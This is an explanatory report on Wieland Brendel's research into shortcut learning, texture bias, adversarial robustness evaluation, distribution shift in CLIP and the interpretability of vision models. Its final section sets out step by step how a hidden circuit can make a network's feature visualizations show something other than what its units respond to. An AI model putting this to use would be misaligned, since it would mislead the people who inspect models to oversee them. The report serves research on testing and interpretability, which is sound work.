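# Wieland Brendel on robustness, interpretability and reliable AI

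## Why does Wieland Brendel think failures on altered or unfamiliar images matter?

Wieland Brendel is a machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany, who studies why neural networks that recognise ordinary images well make mistakes when the images change. He received a diploma in physics from Regensburg in 2010 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from the École normale supérieure in Paris in 2014, according to his biography at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He then joined Matthias Bethge's group at the University of Tübingen. Since 2020 he has led his own group on robust machine learning, now at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute.

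Brendel has published most of his views jointly, in his group's statements of its aims and in papers with co-authors, especially Bethge, the vision scientist Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos. He has also given interviews, including one with the researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr for the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Adversarial Examples* (January 2021). Another, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cyber Valley Podcast with Wieland Brendel* (2024), was largely about farming and education.

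An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, a model may mislabel a photograph of a car after someone shifts the pixel values too little for a person to notice. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training data. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, even in an unaltered photograph.

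### From failures to shortcuts

Brendel's group writes on its Brendel Lab page that neural networks have overtaken humans on a range of complex tasks, yet almost imperceptible changes derail them, they often fail outside their training data, and they need a lot of data to learn a new task. The group attributes all these weaknesses to shortcut learning.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Brendel was one of the paper's four senior authors. As a toy example, the team trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing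 on pictures that broke it, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

Sorting by position and sorting by shape give identical answers on every training picture, so the network could not have learned from those pictures which rule its makers wanted. The two rules also agree on an ordinary test set, because standard practice is to split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part. A high test score therefore doesn't show which rule the network follows. The failures matter because a wrong answer on an altered picture is evidence about the rule behind the right answers too.

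The rule can matter a lot in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. This made it reasonably accurate at the original hospitals, though it had learned little about the disease.

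The group also writes, in its statement for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that models relying on such regularities lack a true understanding of how objects make up a scene and of the natural laws and causal relations that govern it. A person can rely on that understanding when a scene is new. In its theoretical work, the group studies how a model might acquire it.

Networks are well documented to learn shortcuts, but it is less clear how many of their failures this explains. The lab page calls shortcut learning the "core reason" for the failures, the Max Planck statement calls it "a root cause", and the 2020 paper describes adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of it. The last of these claims is the most cautious and has the best support. Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on what someone intended the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues grant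 that people can differ about the intended solution, and that in medicine one may want a system that improves on human performance rather than copying it.

### BagNet: recognition without arrangement

The stars and moons are a toy example, and the main evidence for real photographs comes from a network called BagNet. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed BagNet so that it could not use the arrangement of an image's parts. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the standard benchmark for image classifiers.

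BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN applies the same small filters all over an image. An ordinary ResNet-50 combines information from across the image before classifying it. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each feature in the top layer depended only on a small square patch of the image. They built versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

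The network turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier converts that list into a score for every category, and the network averages each category's scores over all the patches. For category $c$ and an image $x$ with $N$ patches $x_p$, the total evidence is

$$\ell_c(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(x_p)$$

where $f(x_p)$ is the patch's list of numbers and $w_c$ holds the weights for the category. The position of a patch appears nowhere in the formula, and no patch affects what another contributes. Brendel and Bethge point out an odd consequence: a picture of five loose wheels carries more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the model ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle.

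The network's top-5 accuracy (how often its five best guesses included the right category) was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower figure is about the level of AlexNet, the network whose win in a 2012 ImageNet competition started the deep-learning boom.

Because the total is a plain average, anyone can see which patches contributed most to it. The label for tench, a large fish, often came from patches showing fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In one photograph of a cleaver, the apple-like edges of some cucumber pieces produced the answer "Granny Smith".

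BagNet shows that a system can solve most of ImageNet without using how the parts of an object fit together, so a high ImageNet score doesn't prove that a network recognises whole objects. This result doesn't show that ordinary networks, which can use the arrangement of parts, ignore it, so Brendel and Bethge tested that separately in several ways.

They scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local features but breaks up the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people find such pictures much harder. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects of well-spaced patches must add up to the joint effect, and in VGG-16 they nearly did for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Finally, they covered the patches that mattered most to BagNet. This reduced the confidence of two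 ResNets and a DenseNet more than covering the patches picked out by standard explanation methods did, even though those methods had full access to the network under test.

The similarity is closest for VGG-16 and weakens in better networks. ResNets and DenseNets showed stronger interactions between distant parts of an image, and the scrambling method does not work on them, for reasons nobody fully understood at the time. The covering test may not distinguish classifiers that depend on the same patches but combine them differently. For example, two classifiers may both need the cat's eyes, but only one may depend on whether the eyes are in a face. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy at least in part, and their evidence supports that conclusion for networks of that period.

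### Texture or local shape?

If networks rely on local evidence, pictures in which local and global evidence disagree should reveal it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), again with Brendel as a joint senior author, made 1,280 such pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. Four CNNs classified the same pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The full study had nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

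Brendel and his co-authors then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer gave the category away. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, and it coped better with almost every distortion they tried, though not with blurring. The same architecture can evidently learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training data. BagNets could not make the same switch. On the repainted images, the 9-pixel version reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%, down from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, while ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79.0%.

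In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that the rule was about texture. They argue that the borrowed textures carried pieces of local shape and covered the background as well as the object. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up local shape as well. On the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

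This weakens the texture claim more than it weakens Brendel's wider argument. A network that is hardly affected when nine large pieces of a picture change places still makes little use of the whole picture. The dispute is also partly over words. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who had no part in the 2018 study, said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale."

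Kayyam (2026) disagrees with Burgert and colleagues, arguing in a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that purely feed-forward CNNs remain texture-biased because of their architecture, and that more data or augmentation will not remove this bias. That is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 whose shape answers rose from 22% to 81% with no change of architecture.

### What more data changed

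Brendel also co-wrote the best reply to this line of argument. *The bittersweet lesson* (2022) reports that models trained on very large datasets narrow the behavioural gap to human vision. The paper behind it, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images, over 85,120 trials. The best models matched or beat the people on most of the sets.

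The size of the training set had the largest effect. Standard networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million images reached accuracies not seen in standard networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. More sophisticated methods helped less. Adversarial training, which protects a network against tiny tailored changes, made it more fragile under coarse ones, and rotating the image by 90 degrees produced a 50% drop in accuracy. The title alludes to a "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew from the history of AI. According to a 2022 post on the Tübingen blog Machine Learning for Science, more data worked much better than biologically motivated learning strategies.

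The result seems to conflict with the 2020 shortcut paper, which said that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. The two can both be true if more data removes the shortcuts that blur and noise expose but leaves others in place. Still, poor accuracy on distorted images had been a large part of the case that machines see differently from people, and by 2021 that evidence was mostly gone. However, the people had only 200 milliseconds per image, and the machines might not have beaten people who could look carefully. A training set drawn from the web may also already contain pictures much like the test images.

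What remained was a difference in *which* images went wrong. Geirhos and colleagues measured it with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

where $o$ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies. The correction matters because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images even if they never make the same mistake. By this measure most models resembled one another, even when their training differed a good deal, and resembled people much less. The group still holds that the gap is high despite the progress of foundation models, meaning large models with broad training data and many uses, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* page puts on record.

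The group's newest work suggests that some of this gap came from differences in the visual detail that models and people receive, rather than in how they recognise objects. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), with Brendel as last author, blurred the test images before passing them to an existing model. Without any retraining, the model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, halving the remaining gap to the level of agreement between two people. The best blur removed roughly the same fine detail that human vision filters out at short exposures.

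The other half of the gap remains, and some of it may come from the training data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that models fail badly to match human behaviour when joining fragments of an outline into an object, but that they get better at integrating contours as the dataset grows. The paper suggests that photographs from the internet may differ systematically from what people see, partly because photographers avoid objects half hidden behind others.

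### The driving comparison

To illustrate the gap, Brendel's group writes in the Max Planck statement that a person needs a few thousand kilometres of training to drive safely, while a machine needs billions. The comparison is about how much experience each needs, but readers could easily take it to mean that machines also drive less safely. The record of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, bears very differently on these two claims.

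Waymo's driverless cars have a better safety record than human drivers. By the company's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) up to June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by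 earlier versions may be weak evidence about today's cars.

The record is weaker evidence about the amount of training. The 270 million miles were driven in service, so they neither confirm nor refute a figure of billions for training. They do show the scale of the company's operations, which is around a hundred thousand times a learner's few thousand kilometres. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since a learner driver already has many years of practice at seeing, walking and guessing what others will do. Even so, the difference in driving experience is enormous, and the group's point about efficiency still holds.

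The averages also hide failures in particular situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

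Brendel's argument concerns scenes like a closed carriageway, which are uncommon, variable and obvious to almost any human driver. But a car that enters a closure is not necessarily showing shortcut learning, because the fault could lie in its perception, its map or its planning, and the group's experiments address only perception. It is more telling that, according to the regulator, the cars kept entering construction zones after similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and to corrective actions by Waymo.

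## What does he ask of a robustness test?

Brendel and his colleagues on the shortcut paper called for tougher tests of AI systems in *Sometimes too convenient*, which the research network Cyber Valley published on 2 February 2021. They argued that good scores on mainstream tests do not guarantee that a system will work well in everyday use. Geirhos, the paper's lead author, asked for much harder test data that include the unexpected.

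The call gives little detail about how to build a better test, but four demands recur in Brendel's technical papers: an attack must suit the defence it is meant to break, researchers must show that the attack works, inputs presented as unfamiliar must be absent from the training data, and comparisons need error bars. This report, rather than Brendel, groups the demands this way, drawing on papers with different co-authors.

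### An attack made for the defence

A defence is a change to a model or its training meant to make the model resist adversarial examples. To test one, researchers take an image the model classifies correctly, limit how much the pixel values may change, and search within that limit for a version the model misclassifies. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

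A successful search proves that the model is vulnerable. A failed search proves much less, because robustness is a claim about the worst case. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images and $L$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is about the altered image $x'$. Nobody can try every $x'$, so an attack yields only the worst case that it happened to find. The true worst case may be worse, which makes any measured robust accuracy an upper limit. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, give three such figures for a single defence. Its robust accuracy was 32.32% under the attack its designers had used, 8.16% under a stronger one and 0.71% under a third.

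Brendel and eight other researchers wrote guidelines for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They ask the designers of a defence to state what an attacker wants, knows and may change, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The designers should then try as hard as they can to break the defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically for it.

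Existing attacks are not enough to test a new defence, because their inventors tuned them to earlier ones. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the error fastest. A defence can scramble the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The attack then fails, and the defence looks strong until someone finds the right direction another way. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

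They also list checks that can expose a faulty attack. An attack should succeed more often when larger changes are permitted, and with very large changes the model should do no better than guessing. An attack that can use the model's gradients should usually beat one that uses only its outputs. But they warn readers not to follow the list blindly, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences did not.

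By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these defences were now robust. Brendel was one of its three equal first authors. The team chose 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and looked for weak points in each paper and its code. They then designed an attack on each defence around what they found, and circumvented all 13.

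Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defences' designers had, and needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem was the designers' method rather than their tools, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

The team picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They claimed only that a defence needs a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas were worthless. Still, reviewers at selective conferences had accepted all 13, and almost all had come with adaptive attacks, so neither peer review nor a test described as adaptive was much of a safeguard.

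### Proof that the attack works

If adapting an attack takes judgement, readers need a way to tell whether the designers of a defence did it well. The accepted way to discredit an evaluation was to break the defence oneself. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to requiring that anyone who doubts a mathematical proof must prove the opposite, when pointing out the faulty line ought to be enough. In their view a defence should count as not robust until its designers show otherwise. Their test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the designers' attack can find it:

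1. Take a test image and the limit on how far an attack may change it. Make many random variations, some well inside the limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run them all through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inner variations, and another label to the variations at the limit. If it cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
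4. Run the designers' attack on the rebuilt network. Every variation at the limit now counts as an adversarial example, so there is certainly something to find.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to see how hard the search was.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Everything before the last layer stays the same, so anything that hampers the attack on the real defence should usually hamper it in the test too.

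Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defended network classifies 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of them. Its designers report a robust accuracy of 60%. They then run the test, and the attack finds a planted example for only 30 of the 100 images. It missed 70 examples known to exist, so its failure on 60 of the original images is poor evidence that those images are safe. A better attack passes the test because it finds 98 planted examples while random changes find only 10. Its score would have meant little if random changes had found 90. On the original network, this better attack might fool the model on 95 images, which would cut robust accuracy to 5%, or on the same 40, which would make the 60% more believable.

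Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, some of them the same as in 2020, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Nobody had previously broken two of these 11 defences. For one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because part of the network kept changing during the attack. After the team fixed this and let the attack run longer, it found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence included a detector for suspicious inputs, which the original attack had not targeted. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

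All 13 original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the figure of 11 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. In one of the two it missed, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the rebuilt network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted examples were too easy to find. A sound evaluation must pass the test, but passing does not prove that the defence is robust, because an attack can find the planted example and still miss others in the real network.

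The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 models trained this way from the public leaderboard RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the most robust model correctly classified 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. On unaltered images, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

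These figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. By the standard of the 2020 study, they are upper limits because the attacks are not adapted to each model. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that four leading ImageNet models scored between 42.2% and 62.3% under the same attacks.

Robustness of this kind does not make a model classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of the four models, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each model matched people's answers about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because the two models in a pair always gave opposite answers. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people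 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Inputs the model has not met

The usual test for unintentional changes is a set of OOD images, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. This test became much harder to arrange when developers started training on the web, which is full of sketches. In the abstract of a May 2025 lecture, *Robustness and Generalisation in the Era of Web-Scale Data* (University of Freiburg, 2025), Brendel writes that robustness tests revealed a lot about ImageNet models, but that today's foundation models have "largely escaped such systematic analysis".

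His group had already examined one of them, OpenAI's CLIP, twice. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, and does very well on sketches and paintings of ImageNet's categories. Many researchers took this as a sign that it generalises to unfamiliar styles. However, the open-source version was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

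In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues checked whether such look-alikes explained CLIP's scores. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was even more similar. This left the web data no closer to the test than ImageNet was. For the sketch test, they deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million images and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, a relative drop of 10.8%. The corresponding drop on a second test, of artworks and other renditions, was 4.8%. Judging by ImageNet-trained models, a network this accurate on photographs would score only about 14% on sketches. The team concluded that look-alikes explain little of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features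 from large and varied data.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style from the training data instead of just the look-alikes. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers. They set the classifiers strictly, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural really were, and obtained 57 million natural images. They then trained CLIP on these and on two mixed collections of the same size.

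| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce its accuracy on natural images. The pattern was steady from 4 million to 57 million training images, though the team had no larger clean collection to check it on.

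The two studies removed different kinds of images, so their results are compatible even though one finds that similar training images matter little and the other that they matter a great deal. If a test picture is a sketch of a dog, the 2023 method deletes very similar pictures, such as other sketches of dogs, but leaves sketches of cats and chairs, from which CLIP can still learn what sketches look like. The group calls the very similar pictures "sample contamination" and the others in the same style "domain contamination". It ran its new classifiers on the 2023 training data and found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions.

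The measurements are therefore compatible, and the dispute is over what they mean. The 2023 paper had warned that it did not measure true OOD performance, and the 2024 paper "directly challenges" its conclusion. The later paper is more convincing, because CLIP handled drawings much better after training on drawings than after training on varied images in general. But its claim that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation is slightly overstated. An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance, and the team also found that a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given level of performance.

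Blur and noise, which make up much of the older ImageNet-C benchmark, are also common in web images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that are too odd to be common on the web. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, added digital glitches, covered them with geometric shapes or stickers, and brightened and darkened them in a checkerboard pattern. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the web collection LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because a test can be hard for other reasons. To check that the distorted images still held enough information to recognise the objects, the team trained one model on them, and its accuracy on mosaics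 rose from 45.2% to 80.6%.

Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 people across 11,400 trials, with people seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. People did not regain their lead on the stricter test. The best models were about level with the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the lines. On the other three distortions, the best models were far ahead. The team suspects that the models use background pixels as well as the object, so the result is better evidence of reliable labelling than of human-like recognition. Because the test used distorted photographs, it does not overturn the CLIP result on drawings. LAION-C is public, so it will stay unfamiliar to models only as long as developers keep it out of their training data, as the team asks.

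### Error bars on comparisons

The group usually measures how closely models resemble people by error consistency, $\kappa$, which Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Wichmann proposed in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). A value of 1 means that two observers err on the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. On LAION-C, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues inferred that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

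Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, with Brendel as a joint supervisor, give the number a plainer meaning. Suppose that two observers are equally accurate, and that one copies a share $p$ of the other's results and is otherwise independent. They agree on everything copied and, by chance, on a share $e$ of the rest. The observed agreement is then $o=p+(1-p)e$, and

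$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}=p$$

A $\kappa$ of 0.4 thus amounts to copying 40% of the results.

This reading fails when the accuracies differ. If a person is right on 75% of images and a model on 95%, they must differ on at least 20% of the images, so $o$ is at most 0.80. Chance agreement is $0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.05=0.725$, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.27, however similarly the two recognise things. A model that was always right would have a $\kappa$ of 0. Some of the low consistency on LAION-C may therefore come from models being more accurate than people.

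The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by randomly drawing as many trials as the experiment had from its results, allowing repeats, and recalculating $\kappa$. They do this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. With 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the group's 2021 comparison of 52 models.

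When they reanalysed that comparison, the gap remained, but every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, had the same problem. Any of its top ten models on error consistency could have been second best.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, images difficult enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and a confidence interval on every result. LAION-C, which Brendel co-wrote, did not meet this standard. Its 11,400 trials average 600 per person, and Klein and colleagues name it among the studies that reported error consistency without confidence intervals.

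## How far does he trust current interpretability?

Brendel's group wants evidence for explanations of neural networks, as it does for claims of robustness. On its Brendel Lab page, the group calls for explanations that are "reliable, actionable, and predictive". An explanation is predictive if it helps people work out what a network will do with a new input, which experiments can test. Brendel and his co-authors ran such experiments on feature visualization, a popular way of looking inside image classifiers. They now recommend it for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about one.

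According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, the group cares about interpretability because people in fields such as healthcare and justice need to know why a model reached a decision, and because people cannot correct errors they do not understand. Brendel and Bethge built BagNet so that anyone could read off the reasons for its answers, but most networks are not built this way, so researchers have to explain them afterwards.

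### Can people predict what a unit will do?

A unit is a single neuron or channel inside a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Feature visualization creates an artificial image that activates a chosen unit strongly. A program starts from random noise, works out which small change to the pixels would raise the activation fastest, makes that change and repeats. It is searching for

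$$x^*=\arg\max_x a_u(x)$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ for the image $x$. The raw results look noisy, so developers add constraints that favour more natural pictures.

The method is supposed to improve on real photographs by isolating what causes the activation. If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs' faces, the unit may be responding to the whole face or only to the eyes. An artificial image with eyes but no face would suggest that it responds to the eyes.

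Brendel initiated tests of whether people can predict what activates a unit in a neural network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an older CNN, very strongly and very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than novices, and hand-picked units were hardly easier to predict than random ones.

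The visualizations clearly carried some information. The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues point out that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. The team also made the task as easy as it could by pairing an image that produced a very strong activation with one that produced a very weak activation.

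The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim about causes. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows a unit responds to eyes should expect a patch over the eyes to reduce its activation the most.

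The team recruited 323 crowdworkers and gave each at most one kind of reference image. Accuracy was 67% with feature visualizations, 66–67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%. The two lead authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

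*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, defines an explanation's utility as the increase in people's prediction accuracy compared with having no explanation. By this measure, feature visualizations had a utility of seven percentage points, and photographs had about the same. A square patch cannot always cover exactly the part that matters, which limits how accurate anyone can be. But this limit was the same for every kind of reference image, so it doesn't support the claim that artificial images are better at revealing causes.

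### Did larger models help?

There was reason to hope that larger vision models would be easier to understand, because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units has less need to pack several features into one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images.

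With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy varied little between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every model the team tried them on.

Even the 80% accuracy makes the models look more interpretable than they are. For two models, the team replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most, but had learned little about how it responded to other images.

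The team tested about 84 units per model, a tiny share of the total. A pilot study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a sample of this size is enough for comparing averages. The study used 80 neurons of DINOv2, a more recent vision model, and found that, for a fixed budget, judging more neurons is better than judging each one more carefully. The average score for a sample of 30 neurons was typically within 0.014 of the average for all 80, which was about 0.56.

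Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would need more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore developed an automatic measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). It uses a unit's most and least activating images to predict how well people would understand the unit. Its scores correlate well with human results and reproduce the 2023 ranking of models.

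The group is now adapting the measure to use during training, so that networks develop units that people find easier to understand. The risk is that a network could learn to make its most extreme images easy to recognise while the rest of its behaviour stays obscure. In the 2023 study, people's understanding broke down outside those extremes.

### Visualizations that mislead

Brendel also had the idea that a function's maximum reveals too little about the rest of the function, and that someone could exploit this to manipulate visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did so by adding a small circuit to a trained network. Suppose that someone wants a unit that detects feathers to look like a doughnut detector:

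1. Take one existing unit that detects feathers and another that detects doughnuts.
2. Train a classifier to tell photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, and the team's classifier was right 99.49% of the time.
3. Connect all three to a new unit. For a photograph, the new unit copies the feather detector. For an artificial image, it copies the doughnut detector.

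The new unit responds to feathers in every ordinary photograph, but its visualization shows a doughnut. With a small modification, the team made visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no classifier and gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

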